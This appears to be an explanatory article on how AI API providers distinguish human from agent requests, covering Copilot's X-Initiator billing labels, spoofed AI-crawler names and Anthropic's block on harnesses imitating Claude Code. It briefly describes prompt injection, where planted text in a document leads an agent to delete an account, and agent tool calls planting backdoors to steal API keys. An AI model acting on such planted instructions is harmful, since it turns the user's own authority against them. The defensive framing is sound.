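# Verifying whether requests to AI model APIs come from humans or automated agents

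## What a request's origin means and who needs to know it

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their AI models through a model API, an interface that lets software send prompts to a hosted model and receive its answers. Some requests begin with a person typing a question. Others come from a script that runs unattended every night, or from an agent. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses successive actions, and it usually sends many requests to carry out one instruction. Providers sometimes need to tell these sources apart to set different prices or usage limits, or to find out who is behind an attack. Verifying a request's origin means using evidence to test a claim about who or what triggered it.

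Verifying whether a request comes from a human or an automated agent is difficult partly because the question is ambiguous. Software sends every request, including those a person typed, so the question has no answer until someone specifies which part of the process is supposed to be human.

### How a request reaches the model

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, works. When a person types a message, the harness (the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and sends its requests) combines it with standing instructions, a list of available tools, and notes on file permissions and the current directory. It sends all of this to OpenAI's server as one HTTP request, with a credential in a header. The server arranges the parts into a prompt and adds a system message, and the model produces either an answer or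 a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model calls a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and sends everything again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool, and a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

In this format, neither a message's "user" role nor the presence of human writing shows that a person did anything just before the request was sent. Codex writes some of the "user" messages itself, including the one that describes the local environment. Each request also repeats the conversation so far, so the last request of a long run still contains the person's original sentence.

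The credential is more informative, though less than it looks. It is usually an API key (a secret string that software sends with every request) or a login token (which the harness obtains when someone signs in to a subscription account). Anthropic's *Authentication*, the documentation page on credentials for its Claude models, lists three types of key. Requests with a personal key count as the user's own, those with a service account key count as coming from an identity that an organisation has set up for a shared or unattended workload, and those with an older workspace key count as coming from "no one".

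Whether an API key is personal or belongs to a service account doesn't reliably show whether a request came from a human or a machine. Anthropic recommends personal keys for a developer's own scripts, which can run unattended. It also tells people who build web pages to keep the key on their own back end and call the API from there, so a request under a service account may contain a question that a visitor just typed.

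A key proves that the sender holds a secret the provider issued to some account. That suggests who the principal is, meaning the person or organisation that the request is made for and that answers for it, but the account holder and the principal can be different. Many companies send their traffic through a gateway, a server that passes requests on, and according to Anthropic's *LLM gateway* page, the bill then goes to the owner of the credential that the gateway forwards. Other cases are less innocent. For *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed people who were paid a small fee to open accounts and never learned who would use them.

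### One instruction, forty requests

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to fix a failing test, then reads her mail. Over the next 20 minutes, the agent's harness sends 40 requests to the model. How many of those requests count as coming from a human?

| Question | Human requests out of 40 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which program sent it? | 0 | The harness sent all of them |
| Did a person set off this particular request? | 1 | She typed once; tool output led to the other 39 |
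| On whose behalf does it run? | 40 | Every request serves her instruction |
| Does anyone supervise the result? | Anything from 0 to 40 | It depends on what she watches, approves or reads afterwards |

The example is longer than usual but not extraordinary. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, each prompt set off around 10 actions on average and sometimes over 100. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, though Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that in early January 2026 one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes.

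The "1" in the table depends on what counts as setting off a request. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action. Had the developer stayed at her desk and clicked "yes" before every command, a human act would have come before all 40 requests. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether approval sets off a request, which would make the count 40, or only permits it, which would leave the count at 1. Classifying requests by who made the decisions doesn't give a simple answer either, because people in the 400,000 sessions made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it).

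Supervision is the hardest of the four to determine. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They have switched from approving each step in advance to watching the agent work, so a lack of approvals is poor evidence that a session is unsupervised.

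A provider sees even less of this when the agent is somebody else's product. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its public API, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes found a human who wasn't there, since a transcript can contain a person's words without that person steering anything. But it also acknowledges that an agent that looks autonomous from the API may have human review further downstream, where Anthropic can't observe it. The first error raises the estimate and the second lowers it, so 73% is probably a rough figure rather than an upper bound. Anthropic also has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions, so it may be unable to tell that the 40 requests from a customer's own agent belong together.

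### Who needs the answer

**Pricing and quotas.** A provider that charges by the prompt needs to know whether a person initiated each request. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot used to count "premium requests", and GitHub (2026) acknowledged that a quick chat question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost the user the same. GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals* notes that agent features can make several model calls within a single task. GitHub absorbed much of the rising cost until June 1, 2026, when it began charging by tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, regardless of whether a person or an agent initiated the request.

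Flat-rate plans still depend on some idea of normal use. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page says that the advertised limits for its individual Claude subscriptions assume "ordinary, individual usage". Mistakes about a request's origin cost money. If a plan charges only for requests that a person starts, the developer owes for one of her 40 requests. A provider that mistakes all 40 for human prompts charges her for 40 requests instead of one, and a provider that mistakes her typed instruction for an agent's follow-up charges her nothing for the whole job.

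**Regional limits** depend on who the principal is, not on whether a person typed the prompt, and location alone doesn't settle whether they apply. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) complained that companies from restricted regions kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), a policy update effective November 12, 2026 specifies that the ban depends on a company's incorporation, headquarters, majority ownership and control. The same article says that from November 20, OpenAI reviews services that connect users directly to its models, such as routers and gateways.

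A provider that misses a prohibited customer defeats the purpose of the rule, while one that blocks a permitted customer loses a sale and angers someone who did nothing wrong. Even correct enforcement is expensive. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive put the revenue effect of the 2025 ownership rule in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars".

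A provider that cannot tell where requests come from may have to block legitimate users too. According to TechRadar's *Why governance and visibility are the real defense against AI sovereignty risks*, an opinion piece by the head of a security company, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off two new models for all users outside the country. Anthropic could not reliably check who was logging in from where, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans. Access returned two and a half weeks later, though for one of the models only to a small number of approved organisations. OpenAI faced a similar demand and restricted access from the start. It initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, with government approval for each customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

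Someone investigating misuse wants to know who is behind a set of requests and which requests belong to the set. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports on relay servers that hide users' identities and may also be used for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. An investigator who stops at the account holder may suspend someone who lent their name for a dollar, while the actual user moves to another account.

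False alarms affect people doing legitimate security work. One of the riskiest groups of tool calls that Anthropic found involved planting backdoors to steal API keys. The company believes that many such "exfiltrations" were evaluations, but it couldn't be certain from the traffic. Suspending those customers would have blocked people who were testing defences.

**Limits on automated use.** Agents can send requests in faster bursts than people. *Agent Traffic Is Not Human Traffic*, a tianpan.co essay on API design in general, points out that one task can chain 10 to 20 calls within a few seconds, and that an agent looking up 50 items may send 50 calls at once. A cap of 100 requests per minute, set for human use, treats these bursts as abuse and breaks legitimate jobs. If the operator instead raises the cap for everyone, an agent that misreads an error message can keep retrying a request that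 cannot succeed.

The most serious mistake is for the service to accept an agent's confirmation as a human's when an action should wait for a person. A hostile instruction hidden in a document that the agent reads could then trigger an account deletion with the user's full authority. The essay proposes that a money transfer or an account deletion should require a confirmation that an agent can request but only a human can complete.

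### Whether "human or bot" is the right question

Some people who work on web traffic think the industry should stop asking whether a request comes from a human or a bot. *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), from Cloudflare, which sits between websites and their visitors and protects the sites from unwanted traffic, says that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." In this view, a site owner wants to know whether the traffic is an attack, or whether a crawler sends back enough visitors to justify the load.

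Lane (2026) argues in *Forcing People to Prove They Are Robots* that checking whether a visitor is human was always a proxy for checking whether the visitor is accountable, and that it has become a bad one. A CAPTCHA (a puzzle such as picking out traffic lights) on a sign-up page turns away a developer who works through Claude but lets in anyone willing to pay to have it solved. Lane would ask whom the agent acts for, what that person or organization agreed to, and how much the agent may spend or access.

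A third version distinguishes open from disguised automation. CircleID's *Why AI Traffic Needs Its IP Classification* observes that websites distrust traffic from data centres and trust traffic from home connections, which gives operators a reason to disguise automated traffic as home traffic. Its author, who works for an IP-address company, proposes a special label for the network addresses that AI systems use. A reader objects in the comments that anyone who wants to avoid the label will send from an address without it.

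Most of this argument is about websites, where visitors are anonymous by default. It also applies to model APIs, with the large difference that users of an API that requires an account are not anonymous to the provider. Cloudflare describes a trilemma in which an access system can be only two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, and such an API has already given up anonymity towards the provider. An identity-backed key therefore provides a first answer to Lane's question. The account may not identify the principal, however, and closing that gap requires providers to identify customers more thoroughly.

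Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that broad know-your-customer rules, which require sellers to identify their buyers, would hinder speech and put private information at risk. Cato also doubts that regulators could tell dangerous security work from routine work, and expects some firms to leave the field rather than submit to monitoring. This is a strong objection to checking everyone, but it has less force where access already depends on who the customer is. Cato itself accepts that such rules may make sense for early access to the most advanced systems.

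Providers still need to know whether a request is automated, even when they know who is accountable for it. Cloudflare says in the same article that the ability to detect automation "remains critical". A provider that knows the principal knows who answers for a request, but not whether that person chose to make it. For example, a customer's files might be deleted because the customer clicked carelessly or because an agent obeyed planted text. The customer's name is on the account in both cases, but the remedies differ. tianpan.co therefore recommends recording both the agent and the human it acts for, along with the terms of the delegation.

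The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because different decisions depend on different facts about a request. To apply regional rules or investigate misuse, a provider needs to know the principal. To set per-prompt prices or verify human confirmation, it needs to know what triggered the particular request, which it can't observe directly. In the developer's 20-minute session, the only direct record of whether a keypress came before request 23 is in the harness on her machine, and the server receives whatever the harness puts into the request.

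## Labels that the client sets itself

The simplest way for a provider to find out what triggered a request is to have the client report it. The harness can record whether a person has just typed something and attach that information to the request as an origin label, meaning any statement of who or what triggered the request. GitHub based part of Copilot's pricing on such a label, the X-Initiator header, which is a line of text in the HTTP request with the value "user" or "agent". Juhwa-Lee1023 (2026), in *fix(copilot): treat synthetic user messages as agent for x-initiator billing*, explains that Copilot used the value to decide whether a request counted against the user's premium allowance.

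The label implemented GitHub's rule for its agent features: only the prompts a person sends use up premium requests, and the tool calls that follow are free. A Copilot Pro subscription at $10 a month included 300 premium requests, and Pro+ at $39 included 1,500. Extra premium requests cost $0.04 each, and a prompt to an expensive model used several. At $0.04 per prompt, on a model with no surcharge, the developer's 40 requests would cost her 4 cents with correct labels and $1.60 if her client labeled them all "user".

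### How clients worked out the value

Many of the wrong labels came from programs whose developers wanted the labels to be right. One was OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that GitHub has officially supported since January 16, 2026 (GitHub, 2026).

OpenCode inferred the header's value from the messages it was about to send. In two of the three message formats it supported, it checked only the role of the last message, setting the header to "user" if the role was "user" and to "agent" otherwise. This works for a typed prompt, but as Juhwa-Lee1023 points out, messages with the "user" role can also contain tool results, image attachments and other material that the agent produces. When a tool returned a screenshot in such a message, OpenCode labelled the next request "user" and Copilot charged for it.

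OpenCode, like Codex, writes some user-role messages itself. *fix: Prevent excessive Copilot premium request consumption* (ananas-viber, 2026) traces some of the overcharging to these messages. Some of them come from compaction, in which OpenCode has the model summarise a conversation that has grown too long to process. OpenCode sends the request for a summary as a user message, so a rule that checks only the role can't distinguish it from one the user wrote.

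These mistakes led Copilot to overcharge users. In *Consuming significant premium requests*, bowmanjd reports giving OpenCode two or three prompts for a model that used three premium requests per prompt. Copilot should have deducted six to nine premium requests, but it counted 62 prompts and deducted 186, more than half of the monthly allowance.

Other clients made the opposite mistake. According to the code in Hoxha, Gustave-241021 and Rocha's *fix: copilot quota handling*, Crush, another coding agent, labeled a request "agent" if the model had already replied anywhere in the conversation. Only the first prompt therefore counted, even if the person typed more later. bowmanjd says that an earlier version of OpenCode's Copilot plugin had the same flaw, and calls it "an abuse of Copilot".

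Juhwa-Lee1023 proposed a third rule, which sets the label to "agent" if every part of the last message is a tool result, an attachment or an image. The table below applies the three rules to five requests from one conversation. Labels in bold are wrong.

| What happened just before the request | Correct label | Role of last message | Any earlier model reply | Content of last message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
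| The developer types her first prompt | user | user | user | user |
| A tool returns an image in a user-role message | agent | **user** | agent | agent |
| The harness writes a request for a summary | agent | **user** | agent | **user** |
| The developer types a second prompt | user | user | **agent** | user |
| She pastes a screenshot without any text | user | user | **agent** | **agent** |

A client that labels requests by checking the role overcharges the customer, while one that checks for an earlier reply undercharges them. Checking the content can cause either error, because a machine can write plain text and a person can send a picture.

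ananas-viber tried to fill the gap by having OpenCode recognise the fixed sentences that it used in its own machine-written messages, while also treating any earlier model reply as a sign of an agent. Other developers objected to both parts. One pointed out that the history only grows, so after the first tool call every later prompt would count as the agent's. Another warned that the sentence matching would stop working if someone reworded the sentences, and that users could type them to avoid charges. ananas-viber replied that such users would "only be gaming their own billing", but it was GitHub that would have lost the money.

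Recording the cause of a request when it arises is better than reconstructing it later. According to ananas-viber, Microsoft's code editor VS Code labels a request "user" only if it is the first in a tool-calling loop, does not continue earlier work and does not come from a subagent, which is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its job. Zed, another code editor, attaches a purpose to each request. The code in Liam's *Indicate whether a request is initiated by an agent to Copilot API* labels a typed prompt or a request for a commit message (a short description of a code change) "user", and a returned tool result or a file edit "agent".

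Even a client that records the cause of each request needs a clear rule, and GitHub's rule was unclear about subagents. An OpenCode maintainer asked the Copilot team whether calls from subagents could be free, and told the other developers that "the line is blurry". One noted that a subagent might run on a more expensive model than the agent that started it. A client that labelled the subagent's work "agent" could then give away expensive computation while following the wording of the rule.

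GitHub could have compared the labels with the conversations, since both arrive in the same request. An "agent" label can be correct even when the conversation contains no model reply. It looks suspicious there because a person normally starts the exchange, but a subagent's first request has no model reply either, and *fix: quota for subagents in copilot* changed Crush to label exactly these requests "agent". Comparing labels with conversations can catch careless mistakes, but the server can't tell a sentence typed by a person from the same sentence written by the harness.

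### When the label is missing

A client can also leave the header out, and then the provider has to choose a default. Copilot's default was "user", according to *api-proxy* (2026), a fix to GitHub's agent firewall. The firewall controls which outside services an agent can reach. In one of its modes, it forwarded requests to Copilot without an X-Initiator header, and Copilot treated each one as a new prompt from a person.

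Under the fix's assumption that people initiate about 7% of requests in these automated workflows and agents initiate the rest, Copilot should have charged for 7 of every 100 requests. It charged for all 100, about 14 times as many. The size of the error depends on the share that people initiate, so if they typed half of a customer's requests, the same default would only double the bill.

GitHub's Copilot agent wrote the fix, and a developer called lpcox merged it on May 5, 2026. The firewall now sets the header to "agent" only if it is missing. The first version applied only to traffic that the firewall had classified as Copilot's, so it missed requests that OpenCode passed on to Copilot. An automated code review led to a second version that checks the destination address instead.

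The new default is also wrong for some requests. If none of the 100 requests has a label, the firewall marks them all "agent" and Copilot charges for none, although it should charge for 7. At $0.04 each, the old default overcharged the customer by $3.72 and the new one undercharges her by $0.28. The new default is better for a firewall that mostly handles automated workflows, but it would be bad for Copilot's own servers, because any client could then get free requests by omitting the header. If the servers default to "user", a client that omits the header makes its own users pay more.

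The default also affects who notices a mistake. Customers complain when they pay 14 times too much, and most of the comments on ananas-viber's proposal come from people who had lost premium requests. Customers have no reason to look for undercharging, and although bowmanjd reported an undercharge as well, a provider can't count on that. To find undercharging, GitHub would have to test each client itself by sending a known number of prompts and comparing that number with the labels that arrive.

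A provider can also refuse requests that lack a label. According to Docker's documentation page *GitHub Copilot*, Copilot does this with a different header, which identifies the connecting program. A refusal exposes the omission before anyone receives a surprising bill, but it doesn't ensure that the value is true. The Zed code sends the identifier of VS Code's chat feature, although Zed is a different editor.

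### What changed on June 1, 2026

*GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June* (Foley, 2026) reports that GitHub announced the switch to token-based billing on April 27, 2026. GitHub (2026) confirmed on June 1 that the switch was live. GitHub can count tokens on its own servers, so billing no longer depends on the client's label for who started a request.

People who had already paid for a year of Copilot Pro or Pro+ are an exception. They can keep the old system until their plan ends, though GitHub raised the number of premium requests that some models use. GitHub's *What changed with Copilot billing (legacy)* says that these customers then move to the free plan unless they choose another one. They can also cancel early for a partial refund, or switch to a monthly plan and receive credit for the remaining time. For those who keep the old system, whether a request is a prompt or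 an agent's follow-up still affects the bill.

GitHub's stated reasons were the cost of agents, not false labels. When it paused new sign-ups and tightened usage limits in April, GitHub wrote that long, parallel sessions used far more computing power than the plans had allowed for, and that "a handful of requests" now often cost more than the monthly price. The programmer Simon Willison similarly argued that under per-request pricing, a single agent request that uses many tokens cuts into the provider's margin.

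Correct labels would not have solved this problem, because even an accurate client would report a prompt that starts several hours of work as one prompt. GitHub had already begun to limit tokens per session and per week before June, so customers could reach a limit while they still had premium requests left.

### Names in the User-Agent header

Websites have relied for much longer on a similar label, the User-Agent header, in which a browser, search crawler or AI bot gives its own name. The client can write any name there, but some sites automatically let in well-known AI bots or allow them to send more requests than other visitors. An attacker can therefore use one of these names to try to get the same treatment.

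Fastly, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, measured one form of this abuse in *AI Bot Cosplay*. It examined traffic to customers of its bot management service on September 23, 2026, and found about 6.3 million requests that falsely claimed to come from AI bots and tried to fetch private files, such as those containing passwords or API keys. They came from nearly 10,200 network addresses, but about 1,600 of those addresses sent 94% of the requests. Most of these 1,600 rotated through the same dozen bot names.

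Fastly exposed the false names by checking where the requests came from. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the addresses their crawlers use. When a request gives a crawler's name, Fastly checks whether it came from an address on the company's list. Fastly marks the bot as verified if the address matches; otherwise, the name is false or the list is out of date. An address is much harder to fake than a name because the server sends its reply there, so a sender who gives someone else's address never receives the file.

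Fastly counted only impostors that were looking for private files, so the total leaves out fake crawlers that copied ordinary articles. Fastly says that most of the AI bot traffic on its network is genuine. The count shows that forging these names is easy and common, but it covers traffic to websites, not to model APIs, so it doesn't measure how often Copilot clients or other API users send false labels.

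GreyNoise (2026), a company that monitors internet scanning, found similar forgeries from fewer addresses. Between July 28 and August 23, 2026, the same 824 addresses sent traffic under six crawler names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, but none was in the ranges that the four companies publish. The text that the impostors sent to identify themselves as ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, matched the real crawler's exactly, so a filter that reads only the header could not have told them apart. Thousands of other sessions under the ClaudeBot name did come from Anthropic's published addresses.

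GreyNoise recorded 263,849 sessions under the name Google-Extended, all of which must have been forged because no Google crawler uses that name. Website owners put it in robots.txt, the file that contains a site's rules for crawlers, to keep their pages out of AI training. The sessions under all six forged names were also suspicious because none requested robots.txt, while Anthropic's real crawler requested it more often than any other file.

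False names also mislead site owners about the source of harmful traffic. Fastly (2026) gives the example of a company that sees harmful traffic under ChatGPT's name and blames ChatGPT. The company may then block the real service while the impostor returns under another name.

Buckley (2025) explains in *The silent infrastructure crisis* that a site can verify a bot by its address if the operator publishes the bot's addresses or supports reverse DNS, a lookup that finds the domain name belonging to an address. If the operator does neither, the site can't tell the bot from an impostor using its name. Published lists also need regular updates. GreyNoise warns that an old list can make the real crawler look like an attacker.

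Even a successful check doesn't show that a person was involved. OpenAI publishes separate lists of IP addresses for GPTBot, its crawler, and for ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches pages for ChatGPT users. A match with the second list is good evidence that OpenAI sent the request, but the site has to trust OpenAI that a person in ChatGPT asked for the page.

A false claim to be an ordinary browser is even harder to disprove. Cloudflare says that when it blocked the declared crawler of Perplexity, an AI search company, Perplexity fetched pages under a name that imitated Google's Chrome browser on a Mac. A site can reject a false claim to be ClaudeBot by looking up the request's address in a list, but there is no such list for Chrome, because people use it from home, work and hotel networks.

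Model APIs have the same difficulty because coding agents run on their users' own computers and on rented servers, so a genuine OpenCode request can come from almost any address. When a person and an agent use the same laptop, their requests also come from the same address.

### When a self-set label can be trusted

A label that the client sets is reliable only while whoever sets it gains nothing by changing it. A reason to falsify it usually appears when the receiver starts using the label to make decisions. For example, people have little reason to lie in a header that a provider uses only for its own statistics, but they do have one once the provider offers a discount or special access for one of the header's values.

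The developers who write the clients may also benefit from labeling too many requests "agent", even though they don't pay the bills, because this makes their client cheaper to use and can attract users. One commenter on ananas-viber's proposal kept switching between OpenCode and GitHub's own command-line tool because premium requests ran out twice as fast in OpenCode. OpenCode's developers discussed the correct rule in public and asked GitHub about the unclear cases, but providers can't be sure that every developer will do the same.

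A label's reliability also depends on which value benefits the client. Under request-based billing, "user" cost money and "agent" was free, so a dishonest client had no reason to write "user", and the false "user" labels described above were accidents. If a service requires a person to confirm a money transfer, an agent trying to complete the transfer gains by claiming to be a person, so the provider can more safely believe "agent". A provider that uses one header for both purposes therefore has to distrust "agent" for billing and "user" for confirming transfers.

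Websites that check a crawler's IP address remove the incentive to fake its name. An impostor can still call itself ClaudeBot, but these sites will not give it ClaudeBot's privileges. Token billing removed a similar incentive for Copilot's monthly subscribers, who no longer save money when their client labels a request "agent".

This doesn't make their labels accurate. OpenCode mislabelled requests at its own users' expense, and those users noticed because they lost premium requests. If the same bug came back today, a monthly subscriber would see no difference in the bill and probably never report it. Someone still on an annual plan would notice the overcharge, but would still save money if the client labelled every request "agent".

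## Checking that a request comes from an approved application

GitHub stopped relying on the X-Initiator header when it began charging for tokens. A provider that wants to keep a flat monthly price has to limit automated use some other way, such as by accepting subscribers' requests only from its own application. The server then has to determine which program sent a request, rather than whether a person initiated it.

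### Why the same model has two prices

Anthropic sells access to Claude in two main ways. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price and sign in to Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, while developers with an API key pay for every token. The same usage can cost much less on a subscription. A Hacker News user quoted by VentureBeat thought a month of Claude Code on the $200 Max plan could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices.

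A flat price works as long as most subscribers use much less than they could. Anthropic sets five-hour and weekly usage limits on most paid plans, but people's usage is also held down by the time they spend reading, in meetings and asleep. An agent that runs all night can reach the limit every time. Suppose the limits allow $1,000 worth of tokens a month and the average subscriber uses $150 worth. If one subscriber in five hands the account to an agent that uses the whole allowance, the average rises to $320, even though nobody has exceeded a limit. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) makes the same point about OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that many people ran on Claude subscriptions.

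These figures don't show how much Anthropic loses, because they are based on API prices, not the company's costs. The Hacker News estimate was for Claude Code, so Anthropic's own client can be expensive to serve too. But Anthropic can control the pace of its own client's requests and change the software when it wastes computing power.

The difference between the two prices gives other developers a reason to make their programs look like Claude Code. The subscriber's login token doesn't identify which program is sending a request, because any program that holds the token can send it.

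### The dispute over Claude Code

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (effective October 8, 2025) prohibit customers from using the services "through automated or non-human means, whether through a bot, script, or otherwise", except with an API key or where Anthropic explicitly permits it. In practice, this ban on automation separates programs that Anthropic has approved from programs that it hasn't. Anthropic permits Claude Code's requests, for example, even though most of them follow from tool output, not from typing.

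OpenCode, the open-source coding agent from the Copilot cases, let people sign in with a Claude subscription and sent headers that made its requests look like Claude Code's. On January 9, 2026, Anthropic began rejecting those requests. According to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a blog post by a developer who uses both programs, the error message described the credential as "only authorized for use with Claude Code". Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, confirmed that the company had tightened its "safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness."

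Shihipar's main reason was that other harnesses cause bugs and unusual traffic that Anthropic can't properly diagnose, and that users often blame the model when one of these harnesses fails. Claude Code sends Anthropic telemetry, or automatic reports about how the program is running. Other harnesses don't send Anthropic these reports, so it can't easily tell a bug from an attack. Shihipar also acknowledged that abuse filters had automatically banned some users' accounts, which Anthropic was restoring.

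Many developers thought the real reason was money. Both explanations could be true, because a harness that needlessly repeats work causes both strange traffic and high costs. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer hostile". The programmer George Hotz predicted that it would send people to other model providers instead of back to Claude Code. Others thought Anthropic had been lenient. A developer known as banteg pointed out that it had sent "just a polite message" when it could have closed accounts or billed people retroactively at API prices.

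The blog post's strongest complaint is that Anthropic gave no notice, and developers woke up to find automated jobs broken. The post adds that Anthropic enforced the rule six weeks before publishing it. Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* describes the new wording that Anthropic published in the Claude Code documentation in February, under which using a subscription's login token "in any other product, tool, or service" broke the terms. After an outcry, Anthropic said that nothing was changing, which is defensible because the October terms were broad enough to cover such use. But someone who typed every prompt into OpenCode herself could reasonably have believed that "automated or non-human" didn't apply to her.

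In March, according to the same blog post, Anthropic sent OpenCode legal demands, and OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, removed its Claude login. Google had restricted some subscribers in February for connecting Gemini to OpenClaw. OpenAI instead worked with OpenCode to support Codex subscriptions. Under OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*, a participating app can ask permission to use a subscriber's plan, so it has less reason to pose as OpenAI's own app. The subscriber can limit how much of the plan the app uses.

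#### From blocking to billing

On April 4, 2026, Anthropic stopped covering third-party harnesses under its subscription limits, starting with OpenClaw, according to a customer email reproduced in the Hacker News thread *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*. People could still sign in with a Claude account, but they would pay separately for "extra usage". The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy charging extra* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, explaining that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

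Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had since joined OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own harness and then locking out open source. Cherny attributed the decision to "engineering constraints" and said he had just contributed code to OpenClaw to improve its prompt caching. Caching lets a server reuse its work on the part of a conversation it has already processed, so two harnesses can do the same job with very different amounts of computation. Cherny's contribution supports his explanation but doesn't disprove Steinberger's, because a company can face real capacity limits and also prefer that customers use its own product.

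In May, Anthropic proposed separate subscription budgets for interactive and programmatic use. According to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*, the existing limits would cover interactive use of Claude's apps, and a monthly credit of $20 to $200, spent at API prices, would cover programmatic use. Programmatic use included third-party apps, the Agent SDK (Anthropic's kit for building agents), and "claude -p", which runs Claude Code without an interactive session, for example from a script. If the plan had gone ahead, Anthropic would have needed to distinguish interactive from scripted use of Claude Code. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described the plan as a sign that "all-you-can-eat" subscriptions might not survive the use of agents. Theo Browne, a developer quoted in the blog post, estimated that the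 change would make programmatic use 25 times as expensive.

Anthropic paused the plan on June 15, the day it was due to start, according to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). In October it introduced monthly API credits instead. *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 or $200 for the two sizes of Max plan. These are the same amounts as in May, but the credit now adds to the plan's limits instead of replacing them. Subscribers have to run their software with an API key to spend the credit, so Anthropic is paying them to identify their automated work rather than trying to detect it.

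#### The rules now

Anthropic reserves subscription logins for ordinary use of its own applications. Other developers may not offer a Claude login in their products, route requests through subscribers' plans or store subscribers' credentials. A company may host Claude Code for its customers, but it must leave the program unmodified and let each customer sign in with their own credentials. Anthropic may enforce these rules without notice.

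| What sends the request | Credential | How the customer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with a person at the keyboard | Claude plan login | From the plan's limits |
| Claude Code from a script, or the Agent SDK | Claude plan login | From the plan's limits |
| Claude Code from a script, or the Agent SDK | API key from the organisation linked to the plan | From monthly API credits, then per token |
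| A third-party harness | The customer's API key | Per token |
| A third-party harness | Claude plan login | Unclear, probably per token |

The last row is unclear because Anthropic's statements conflict. In June it said that use through third-party apps still counted against plan limits. But Invidious Musings' *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a blog post from July, reports that signing in to Pi, another coding agent, with a Claude plan displayed a warning that Anthropic would bill the usage per token, and the charges did go to extra usage. The June statement may refer only to apps built with the Agent SDK, but Anthropic didn't say so.

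On November 17, 2026, Anthropic began testing linked billing, according to *Claude 关联计费测试上线，第三方应用 AI 消费能“按需结算*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. The third-party app sends requests from its developer's own account, and the customer authorises Anthropic to charge them for those requests, up to a monthly cap of at most $50 during the test. The app has no reason to imitate Claude Code, because it uses its own name and its requests are billed at the metered price.

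The first two rows of the table matter most for telling humans from agents. A person typing into Claude Code and an unattended script that calls it can use the same login and the same allowance. Even if Anthropic recognised its own client perfectly, it would still need another way to tell whether a person was typing.

### What a server can check

Headers are the easiest evidence to read, but an impostor can easily copy them. A server can also examine the structure of the request. Every harness assembles its prompts in its own way, and a provider knows how its own harness does it. This check detects programs that copy the headers but not the prompt structure. It can also wrongly flag legitimate users, because a company's gateway may alter their requests, and a genuine client may look unfamiliar just after an update.

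A server can compare a request with telemetry, the reports that the official client normally sends. If a program identifies itself as the official client but sends no telemetry, its identity is doubtful. This isn't conclusive, since some users turn telemetry off and some company firewalls block it.

Combining several such signs makes mistakes less likely, but even a small error rate matters when nearly all users are genuine. Suppose a provider has a million genuine users and 10,000 impostors, and its check catches 90% of the impostors but wrongly flags 0.5% of the genuine users. The check would flag 9,000 impostors and 5,000 genuine users, so if the provider automatically banned everyone flagged, more than a third of the bans would be wrong. Rejecting the request with an explanation does less damage than banning the account, and it lets genuine users report the problem.

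The impostors that a check misses are much harder to notice, because the provider counts them as users of its own client. According to VentureBeat, the developer Ed Andersen suspected that some of Claude Code's apparent popularity came from programs posing as it. A provider can look for indirect signs, such as official-client traffic growing much faster than downloads, or bug reports about features that the client doesn't have.

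### Why a program can't keep a secret from its user

A provider could hide a secret key in its application, have the application sign every request with it, and reject requests that lack a valid signature. This works against someone who only sees the requests from outside, but not against the application's own user, who controls the computer it runs on.

The application needs the key to sign a request, so the key or something equivalent has to be in the computer's memory. To find it, the computer's owner can inspect the program's files and memory or watch the program run. The provider can slow this work by scrambling the code and changing the key often. But each new version has to contain whatever it needs to produce a valid request, and the provider has to give that version to everyone, including the people it wants to keep out.

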